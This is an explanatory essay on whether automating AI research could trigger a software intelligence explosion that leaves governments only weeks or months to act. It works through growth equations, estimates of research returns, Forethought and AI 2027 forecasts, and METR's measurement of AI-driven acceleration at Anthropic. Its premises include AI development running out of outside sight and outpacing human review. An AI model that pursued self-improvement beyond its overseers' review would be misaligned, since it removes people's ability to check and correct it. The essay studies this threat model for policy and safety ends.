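# The case that the actionable window before runaway AI progress could be weeks or months

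## What the argument claims and what it assumes

A software intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI software, without needing more or better chips. Some researchers expect one to follow once AI systems do most of the work of AI research. Some of them also think it could happen so fast that everyone else, including governments, would have only weeks or months to notice and act. The fullest recent statement of this argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They describe years of advances happening in months or less, and warn that the window for action may close once the process begins. They say early evidence supports this possibility, but do not forecast it.

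### How AI systems improve, and how they could improve each other

Developers train a modern AI model by using software to repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside it until it performs well on a huge body of data. For a leading model, this can take three months or more. Developers then change the model further in post-training, for example by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its successes shape what it does next. Post-training takes much less time than training a new model, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

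Running a finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is a separate activity called inference. All of these activities use computing capacity, or compute. Inference compute is used to run finished models, and experiment compute is used to test research ideas. A company with a lot of inference compute can run many copies of one model at the same time.

"Software" here means nearly everything about an AI system except the chips, including the model's design, the training method, the data, and the surrounding programs that let a model use tools or work through a long task. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) divides software progress into efficiency improvements, which let a system do the same work with less compute, and capability improvements, which let it do work that earlier systems did badly or not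 at all. If the system is an AI researcher, efficiency improvements let more researchers run on the same chips, and capability improvements make those researchers better.

AI systems that are good at research create a feedback loop. They enlarge the effective research workforce, the larger workforce builds better AI systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce again. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each turn of the loop takes the generation time. It runs from when an AI system starts on an improvement to when the improved system starts on the next one.

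A feedback loop can be too weak for anyone to notice. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the subject, gave an example in the 2014 post *Superintelligence 6*. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. Google then saves 0.05% of its work time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. The effect grows with the share of the work that the product does, which is why so much of the discussion focuses on full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do every task in AI research and development at least as well as the human staff.

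### The window, the acceleration and the date

The actionable window is the time between the first sign that would justify intervention and the last moment when intervention would still work. People often confuse it with the duration of the acceleration. If an acceleration lasts twelve months and people recognise it in month nine, they have three months at most, and less if intervention would stop working before the acceleration ends. The window can also be longer than the acceleration, for example if a convincing sign appears a year before the acceleration starts.

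When the explosion starts is a separate question from how long the window lasts. An explosion in 2028 could leave a window of two years, while one in 2045 could leave two weeks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the arrival of human-level AI from the speed of what follows. On speed, they ask whether the gains would be "observable in time to respond", which is much closer to the question of the window than any forecast of the start date.

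Much of the confusion comes from mistaking striking figures about pace for the time available to react. A pace multiple is how many times faster AI progress is than in some reference period. In the central illustration from Chan and colleagues, progress reaches ten times today's pace about a year and a half after full automation, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks. In this illustration, somebody with access to the right numbers could have most of the year and a half to react.

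It is less clear whether anyone could read those numbers correctly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which improvements arrive at random moments, at a rate that rises with the capability already reached. Even for an observer who knows all the model's parameters, the uncertainty in the forecast never shrinks relative to the time left before the explosion. If the best estimate was once "twelve months, give or take six", it can later be no better than "two months, give or take one". In this idealised model, the observer sees every useful idea at the moment it takes effect. Real observers see papers, product releases and patchy records, so their forecasts are presumably worse.

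### From Good's machine to software alone

The mathematician I. J. Good put forward the basic idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord points out that Good's wording only implies the repetition, in which a first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Good's passage gives no timescale.

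In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified "takeoff", the passage from human-level to radically superhuman machine intelligence, by how long it takes. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. A takeoff of some months is moderate on this scale, and one of several weeks falls between fast and moderate. The present argument therefore describes a slower change than the overnight transformation many readers associate with the book. Bostrom's timescales measure the machines' progress and do not specify how much of that time people could use.

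The ranges rest on a formula: a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the "optimization power" that people and machines apply to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise after the system reaches human level, first because success attracts money and talent, and then because the system passes a "crossover" beyond which it does most of the work of improving itself.

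In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace rewrote this reasoning as ten numbered steps, including several that the chapter leaves unstated. One added step is that recalcitrance must not grow much between crossover and superintelligence. Another, which Grace found the most controversial, is that rapid progress before crossover must either become explosive by itself or bring crossover close. Grace did not think the argument as a whole succeeded. Bostrom had also suggested that a human-level AI might leap ahead by quickly reading the whole internet, and a commenter on the post asked why it would not have read most of it already on the way to human level. That is roughly what happened, since developers trained language models heavily on internet text long before those models could do research. This source of a sudden jump is therefore largely used up.

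Current versions of the argument focus on software because any acceleration that fits into months has to come mostly from there. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops by their delays. An AI that improves AI software has to wait about three months for a new model to train. An AI that designs better chips has to wait many months for factories to adopt the design and produce a stock of chips. Building new chip factories takes years. The software loop would probably also come first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have all the data on how their own staff do it.

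Leopold Aschenbrenner brought this version to a wide audience in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner imagined replacing the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading laboratory with more than 100,000 times as many automated ones, and suggested that these could deliver five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in a single year. At the recent rate, which the chapter puts at about half an order of magnitude a year (a bit more than a tripling), that would take ten years. In 2025, Eth and Davidson gave the argument a more careful economic treatment. They concluded that, if a software intelligence explosion occurred, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, without additional chips.

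### The premises

The case for a window of weeks or months rests on five premises that its proponents state openly.

1. **Research gains compound.** Each improvement in AI software adds enough research labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Economists express the balance as the returns to research effort, r, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.
2. **AI systems can improve without retraining.** Developers, or the AI systems themselves, can make large gains through post-training and similar changes, so that the loop need not wait months for each new model.
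3. **A huge workforce is available at once.** Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's existing compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's models. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Davidson, in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, suggests that the people behind the biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits".
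4. **The development happens out of outside sight.** Companies use their newest systems internally first, and a good deal of automation could take place there before outsiders learn of it.
5. **Research outruns human review.** AI systems produce results, and successors, faster than people can check them or decide what to do about them.

Compounding, improvement without retraining and the instant workforce all shorten the acceleration. Secrecy and the failure of review don't change how long it lasts, but they reduce the time people have to act during it.

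Two more premises usually go unstated, or appear only among the caveats.

6. **Near-full automation arrives abruptly.** AI goes from helping with research to doing almost all of it with little warning in between.
7. **Nobody acts on earlier signs.** Companies and governments carry on as before until the acceleration is under way.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

Compounding gets the most attention, and it is far from settled. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, fitted a model of AI research to data on recent progress and found a software intelligence explosion in 49% of simulated cases. Forethought had earlier estimated a roughly 50% chance that the software loop accelerates by itself, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. But a short, dangerous burst of progress does not require compounding. Even if r is below 1, progress speeds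 up when AI systems first take over the research, because labour suddenly increases, and the speed-up then fades. If the burst is large enough, people could still face an unfamiliar and much more capable system within months.

Without the sudden workforce, however, compounding starts rather slowly. Chan and colleagues calculate the year and a half from today's rate of software progress, leaving out any initial jump from a larger workforce. On their central figures, then, an acceleration that is over in a few months needs both the workforce, to start fast, and compounding, to become a runaway process.

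Whether AI can improve without retraining matters more for a window of weeks than for one of months. If each turn of the loop takes three months, the four turns in a year could still carry AI a long way, provided each generation is much better than the last, so a window of some months is still possible. But a fixed delay rules out growth that would become infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that such growth requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero, and Li and colleagues get a matching result when they add a fixed delay to their model. With a three-month generation time, the window could be only a few weeks if people were late to recognise the runaway progress, but not otherwise.

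If the acceleration lasts only three months, there would be very little time to act even with everything in plain view, so secrecy and the failure of review merely strengthen the argument. If it lasts three years, the argument depends almost entirely on them, because the window shrinks to a few weeks only if people fail to see the acceleration, or fail to act on it, for most of that time. Sarma and colleagues describe how people could fail to see it, with capabilities climbing quickly inside the laboratories while the wider economy is slow to adopt them and shows little change. Institutions could fail to act even without secrecy, because, as Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues, the world would have to settle hard questions far faster than its institutions were built to, with little room for long deliberation or trial and error.

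Whether the window can open before the acceleration begins depends on the argument's unstated premises. There are good reasons to doubt that automation will arrive abruptly. According to Sarma and colleagues, the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to speed up its own development slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. Forethought also considers an extremely sudden start unlikely, because every feedback loop has built-in delays. Automation is already advancing quickly, but visibly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's published measurements of its own research and development work, which show that AI completed 1% of it with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

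Eth and Davidson say they describe what would happen by default, with companies pursuing their short-term interests and no social factors slowing them down. They add that powerful people might coordinate to avoid a bad outcome, and that they wrote partly in the hope of prompting a change of course. But AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to remain difficult for years, and Sarma and colleagues observe that no single milestone of this kind brought a dramatic change in policy.

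The window opens when a sign appears that would justify intervention, whether or not anyone responds to it. If automation comes gradually and governments ignore it, the window was long and they wasted most of it. That may end just as badly as a short window, but it is a different problem. Emergency plans drawn up in advance help when time is short, but they do much less for a government that has the evidence and will not act on it.

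The argument could still support a worrying conclusion if some of its stated premises were false, but not if both of its unstated premises were. If automation comes gradually and people respond to what they see, the window for action would open before even a very fast acceleration began, perhaps years before.

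## How compounding could turn years of progress into months

Almost every calculation of how fast a software intelligence explosion would go starts from one equation. The economist Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe how research drives growth in a whole economy. AI forecasters have since borrowed it, with software in the place of technology:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, a single number for how good AI software is, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how fast and how well they work. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) are easier to understand after dividing both sides by A, which turns the equation into one about percentage growth:

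growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

λ measures how much extra labour helps. If the workforce doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^λ, which is 2 when λ is 1 and about 1.4 when λ is 0.5. β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Every doubling of software quality divides the growth rate by 2^β, unless the workforce grows to make up for it.

While people do the research, E depends mostly on hiring. After full automation it depends on A, because the researchers are themselves software. If an improvement halves the compute that each automated researcher needs, the company can run twice as many on the same chips. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes

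growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. A doubling of software now has two opposite effects on the growth rate: the larger workforce multiplies it by 2^λ, and the growing scarcity of ideas divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, each doubling comes sooner than the last. That is the same as saying that r, which is λ divided by β, exceeds 1. At exactly 1, growth stays steady. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and progress fades.

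The step from A to E is sound if all the progress makes AI cheaper to run. If progress makes AI more capable, the company gets better researchers rather than more of them, and Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective workforce still grows in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ord argues that a model in which A measures efficiency describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, but not an intelligence explosion. Ord still treats the model as something of a lower bound, because an automated workforce could also put some of its effort into becoming more intelligent.

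### A tenfold pace in seventeen months

In their supplementary materials, Chan and colleagues put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. When software doubles, the larger workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, but ideas become harder to find, which cuts that speed roughly in half. Progress ends up 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements currently take to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. Reaching a tenfold pace requires 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. Nine doublings take about 17 months in total and make software several hundred times as good as at the start.

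The same sum gives a general formula. If D is the length of the first doubling, the pace reaches ten times its starting level after

0.9 × D / (1 − 2^−(λ−β))

Most of the acceleration comes late. In the smooth version of the model, the pace of AI progress takes about nine and a half months to double, under five months to double again, and less than two and a half to double a third time. After nine months, an observer would see progress at about twice its old speed and could mistake it for an ordinary good year.

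The times for an endless series of doublings add up to 19 months, at which point software quality is infinite. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has broken down by then, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Li and colleagues rechecked the calculation and showed that, if improvements arrive at random moments, the 17 months is only an average. When each improvement doubled software quality, quality became infinite between about 10 and 32 months after the start in 90% of cases. That spread comes from random timing alone, with λ and β known exactly.

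### Where the estimates of r come from

Nobody knows λ and β exactly. The values are averages over three fields of AI research, from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) published with the research organisation Epoch AI.

If software has been improving at a steady percentage rate, then E^λ / A^β must have stayed constant, and r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubles over some period while software doubles 1.4 times, r is 1.4. To estimate r this way, Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling as a stand-in for effort. They compared these counts with existing estimates of how fast software had improved in each field.

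The central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1 for explosive progress. But the ranges that should contain the true value with 90% probability are very wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields. The last two ranges extend below 1, so progress in those fields could plausibly fizzle out.

Li and colleagues show how much this affects the dates. They turned the range from 0.73 to 2.09 into a probability distribution, kept β at 1.01, and found a 74% probability that r exceeds 1. Among those explosive cases, the median time to the infinite point was about 17 months, but 15% took more than five years and 7% took more than ten, because an explosion can be very slow when r is just above 1.

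Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the data behind these estimates are poor. Language models depend on residual connections, for example, a design feature that owes a lot to computer vision research, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort that produced the progress. Adding every vision paper would include a lot of irrelevant work. The omission biases r only if the missing fields grew at a different rate from the counted ones. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than company research, which would make the true r higher than their estimate, though they add that academic ideas may matter less for the largest models. They also measured software progress as a single average rate, so they had to assume it was steady, even though the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up.

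A more serious difficulty is that compute grew very quickly during the whole period, whereas a software intelligence explosion would, by definition, have to happen without that growth. Chan and colleagues accept that this would bias the estimate of r upwards. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is plentiful but fairly small ones when it is scarce, so some of the apparent software progress depended on having more chips.

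Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, which counts compute as part of the research effort. They used figures from OpenAI, where compute spending had been growing about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, and assumed that software efficiency was improving about threefold a year. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, puts r a little below 1. If compute then stops growing while labour continues to grow, they think all their estimates should be divided by three, which puts every one below the threshold. This adjustment depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, and the evidence on that is limited.

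Estimates of r may also be too low. Most leave out post-training and the surrounding programs that let models use tools. Chan and colleagues also suggest that a more capable researcher may be worth more than the proportional assumption implies, because even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Nobody has reliably quantified these corrections, so we can say only that r could well be above 1.

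### Why r does not settle the speed

Suppose, though, that r really is about 1.4. It is tempting to think that the 17 months then follows, but it doesn't.

If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.36, their ratio is still about 1.4, so the explosion still happens. But their difference is only 0.14 instead of 0.39, and each doubling takes 91% as long as the last. With the same first doubling of 4.5 months, the formula gives about 44 months to reach a tenfold pace. Software would also have to become about 14 million times as good by then, compared with a few hundred times in the original calculation, and there may not be that much room for improvement.

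The test matters because 1.40 is an unusually high value for λ. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast. Ord gives 1 as the usual ceiling, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Even at λ = 1, with r unchanged, reaching the tenfold pace takes 23 months.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that exponents above 1 are unrealistic, but say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately and hope the ratio is still about right. In a period of steady growth, any pair with the same ratio fits the record equally well, so 1.40 and 1.01 fit no better than 0.5 and 0.36. The 17-month figure depends on the difference between the two exponents, which these data can't determine. It is a good illustration of how compounding works but a weak estimate of how long the acceleration would take.

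The form of the equation is also a choice. Because growth depends on a power of A, any lasting acceleration, however slight, leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord gives dA/dt = A × log A as a counterexample. Under that equation, software improves faster than any exponential and keeps accelerating, but never reaches infinity.

### The jump at the start

Chan and colleagues assume that research starts at today's rate of progress. But a company that has just automated its research also gains an enormous workforce, so it would presumably start at a faster rate. Suppose it starts eight times as fast. The first doubling then takes about 17 days, every later doubling shortens in the same proportion, and 17 months becomes about two. Because the pace starts at eight times today's, it passes ten times after only two weeks and reaches eighty times by the end of the two months.

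| Assumptions | λ | β | First doubling | Time for the pace to rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 4.5 months | 17 months |
| Same r, smaller exponents | 0.50 | 0.36 | 4.5 months | 44 months |
| Eightfold jump at the outset | 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 days | 2 months |
| Eightfold jump, smaller exponents | 0.50 | 0.36 | 17 days | 5.5 months |

Changing r cannot shrink the window to weeks. As long as the first doubling takes four and a half months, the whole acceleration has to take longer than that, however fast the later doublings are. A window of weeks requires either a large, abrupt jump at the start or people noticing very late. In the 17-month case, someone who noticed in month sixteen would have only weeks before progress reached ten times today's pace, but it would already be running at about six times today's pace.

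The size of the jump is hard to predict, and the growth equation is a bad guide to it. If a company goes from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions, labour rises about a thousandfold. Under the equation, research would immediately become about 16,000 times as fast with λ at 1.40, or about 32 times as fast with λ at 0.5. Economists have checked the equation against economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and Ho and Whitfill warn that it may be badly wrong for a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude in a few years. It has no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it implies that an infinite workforce would finish all possible research instantly. Real researchers have to run experiments and wait for the results. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version that includes such a limit, but Ho and Whitfill note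 that its parameters are harder to estimate.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates the jump separately. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Five AI researchers they surveyed guessed that this would make overall progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so they read this as a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers estimated the separate sources of gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. The growth equation gives a 15-fold speed-up with a λ of 0.6 and half the weight on compute.

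Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 for the size of the jump, with a median of 8. They went below most of the individual figures partly because weaker AI systems will have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives. The median of 8 is a serious estimate, but it rests largely on what a handful of people think would happen in a situation none of them has seen.

The speedup from AI's help with research may also grow to eightfold over several years rather than jump there. The equation shows how a large initial speedup can lead to much faster progress later, but it can't predict whether the initial speedup will come as a surprise. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research today therefore matter a great deal to the argument.

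### Forecasts of compressed progress

Forethought combined the jump with three other uncertain quantities. The first is r, with a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The second is the benefit of extra parallel labour, which determines how quickly progress speeds up or slows down for a given r. The third is how much further software can improve before it reaches what Davidson and Houlden call effective limits. They estimate that this remaining improvement equals 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. They assume that r falls steadily as software approaches those limits, so even a successful explosion eventually slows. Forethought then ran the model many times, each time with values drawn at random from these ranges.

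The estimate of r depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden start with 1.4, based on data from computer vision. They double this because better training methods produce more capable researchers as well as cheaper ones, then raise it to about 4 to allow for post-training. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines to invent new methods for. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because the easy ideas will have been used up by about 2030, leaving 1.2. They give a reason for each step, but without the doubling for capability the same steps give about 0.6, which is too low for a compounding explosion.

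These are the results, as rounded by Forethought:

| Amount of progress, at recent rates | Squeezed into one year or less | Squeezed into four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The percentages apply only once a company has fully automated its research, and only if it never pauses to understand what its systems have built, check their safety or consult its lawyers. They also exclude any growth in compute, which would speed up progress further. Davidson and Houlden ran a separate version that accounted for the need to retrain models, and the numbers barely changed.

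At Davidson and Houlden's median values, compounding adds very little to this result. The first few doublings each take about 97% as long as the one before, and progress starts to slow once software has improved by a few factors of ten. Three years of overall progress in one year means six years of software progress, since software is assumed to supply only half of the usual total. A sixfold jump in the pace of software progress would deliver that even if the pace then held steady. The range they chose gives a jump of at least six a probability of about 60%, which is almost exactly the headline figure.

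Compounding matters more in the four-month column. To fit three years of progress into four months, software must improve at an average of 18 times its recent rate, and only about a fifth of the assumed range for the jump is that high. The rest of the 40% must come from cases that combine a strong start with a high r.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, uses a different method and reaches a faster explosion. It estimates how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI assistance, then divides that time by the speed-up expected from AI. If a step would take people five years and AI makes the work ten times as fast, the step takes six months. The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which matches the best human programmers but may still lack their judgement about which research is worth doing. A later one is a superhuman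 AI researcher. In the scenario, getting from the superhuman coder to superintelligence takes less than a year.

This method depends less on r, which avoids some of the difficulty of measuring it, but more on the speed-ups. According to Forethought, the superhuman coder in the *AI 2027* analysis makes software progress 5 times as fast, and the superhuman researcher makes it 417 times as fast. Forethought's own range for the speed-up goes no higher than 32 times, for a system that is probably closer to the coder. By a rough comparison, Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median *AI 2027* forecast.

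In December 2025, a new model updating *AI 2027* put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mostly because it forecast less help from AI before that point. The revision mainly affects when an explosion would start. If anything, weaker help beforehand would make the eventual change more abrupt.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

In a 2025 discussion of the Forethought paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter accepted that the forecast's model was simple but thought the paper looked far more rigorous than its evidence allowed. The paper estimates that fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning could make it 3 to 30 times as efficient, and the commenter asked why the figure shouldn't be 300 or 3 million. The commenter argued that casual readers would see a long paper full of statistics and overestimate how much anyone knows.

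Davidson conceded much of this, acknowledging that the figure for fundamental improvements was "especially ungrounded" and that the true uncertainty about the limits was wider than the model's range. The paper's stated aim had been to work out exactly how dramatic the explosion would be, and Davidson removed the word "exactly". An earlier draft had contained more warnings, but reviewers found them excessive.

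Davidson did not concede the main criticism. He replied that the model takes only four lines of code, and that most of the paper tries to estimate the inputs from several angles. Dropping the simulation, he argued, would have left the same guesses in place while making it harder for others to see what follows from them or to substitute their own. This seems right, because a forecaster who says "probably a few years' worth in a year" without a model has also made assumptions about the jump and the limits, and nobody can check them. But the defence works best for people who open the model and change the inputs, since someone who hears only "60%" learns very little about what that number depends on.

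Another reader in the discussion asked where an automated workforce would get its data, since much recent progress came from training on text that already existed. Davidson agreed that this was one of the biggest weaknesses of the model and of most thinking on the subject, but suggested that AI systems might produce material much better suited to the skills they lacked. Someone else doubted that a brilliant researcher can be counted as some number of ordinary ones. Davidson replied that the model extrapolates from small differences in ability, assuming that each further step up speeds research by the same proportion. Davidson checked this against other data and found that a tenfold increase in effective training compute made researchers about 2.2 times as productive, compared with the 4 times implied by the paper. Davidson admitted that the paper may have given capability too much weight,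 which matters because the adjustment for capability doubles r.

A version of the model in which AI's help builds up over five years produced a more dramatic explosion, with a 32% chance of ten years' progress in one. A third reader asked why, since the earlier systems would be expected to use up the easy gains. Davidson explained that the gradual version starts earlier, so it also uses a higher r and more distant limits, and that if those inputs are left unchanged, it gives a slower explosion.

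After a commenter found an arithmetic error in the paper's estimate of the limits, Davidson reran the model with much more room for improvement beyond the human brain, up to 16 factors of ten instead of 10. The chance of compressing three years of progress into one hardly changed. The chance of compressing ten years into one rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of fifteen years in four months went from practically zero to about 10%. So the limits, which are the paper's most speculative estimate, have little effect on whether the explosion would be fast but a large effect on how far it could go before it stopped.

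## How much AI has already sped up AI research

The current speed of AI research matters a great deal because a faster starting pace proportionally shortens every duration in these models. It also affects how abrupt the change would be. Forethought's median guess was that full automation of AI research would make software progress eight times as fast. If AI already makes it two and a half times as fast, the remaining increase is a little over threefold, and anyone measuring the speedup has already had some warning.

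### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, and Anthropic invited its researchers to examine internal data and interview staff. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. The scores included those of unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment from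 the companies it examines, though they give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026).

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. It compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. Bot Mutiny puts the later rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

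With models from every developer in the sample, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the acceleration an artefact. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so their scores could obscure a real change. A ratio of 1.4 means about five extra months of progress a year, and 1.9 means about eleven.

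Including unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and otherwise kept its old pace. That explanation is hard to maintain when the internal models are included.

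All of this concerns what METR calls well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. AI has improved fastest on such tasks, but much of research involves other kinds of work. The doubled pace may therefore overstate how quickly the models are improving at research.

Lorica reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other causes more important in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase over the baseline pace, AI alone would bring Anthropic to about 1.7 times that baseline, compared with 1.9 when other causes are included. For all developers, the same calculation gives about 1.3 times the baseline.

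Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are still quite unsure how to read it. The estimate of a doubled pace deserves considerable weight because it is an informed judgement by people who saw the data, but others can't reproduce it.

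Anthropic's own figures also suggest that AI has sped up AI research. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In a separate review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But both speedup estimates rely on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent measurements would be.

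### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes some of what AI systems have done to speed up AI research, which a benchmark index may not show. In one test, repeated with every new model, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

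This is superhuman work, but the task is about as favourable as any in research. People have set the goal, each attempt is scored within moments, and a failed attempt takes almost no time or computing power. The starting code presumably also had a lot of room for improvement. Engineers have spent years tuning the code that trains leading models, so a 52-fold saving is unlikely there.

In another project, which left more to the AI, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers spent about a week and closed roughly 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses,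 designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production models. In AI research, methods that work in small experiments often disappoint at scale, which is one reason a company needs so much compute for experiments.

Anthropic says large gaps remain in choosing goals, including deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. To try to measure progress on a small part of this, it found 129 moments in real working sessions when an employee had taken a wrong turn. It showed different Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the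 time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice was poor, so 64% does not mean Claude has better judgement than the staff. The rise of 13 points in five months is more informative, because Anthropic tested every model on the same moments.

The company doubts that the remaining gap will slow progress much. It argues that great new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can steer far more work than before. The argument seems right that there would be some speed-up, but it doesn't establish a runaway process, because the human share of the work, however small, would then limit the pace.

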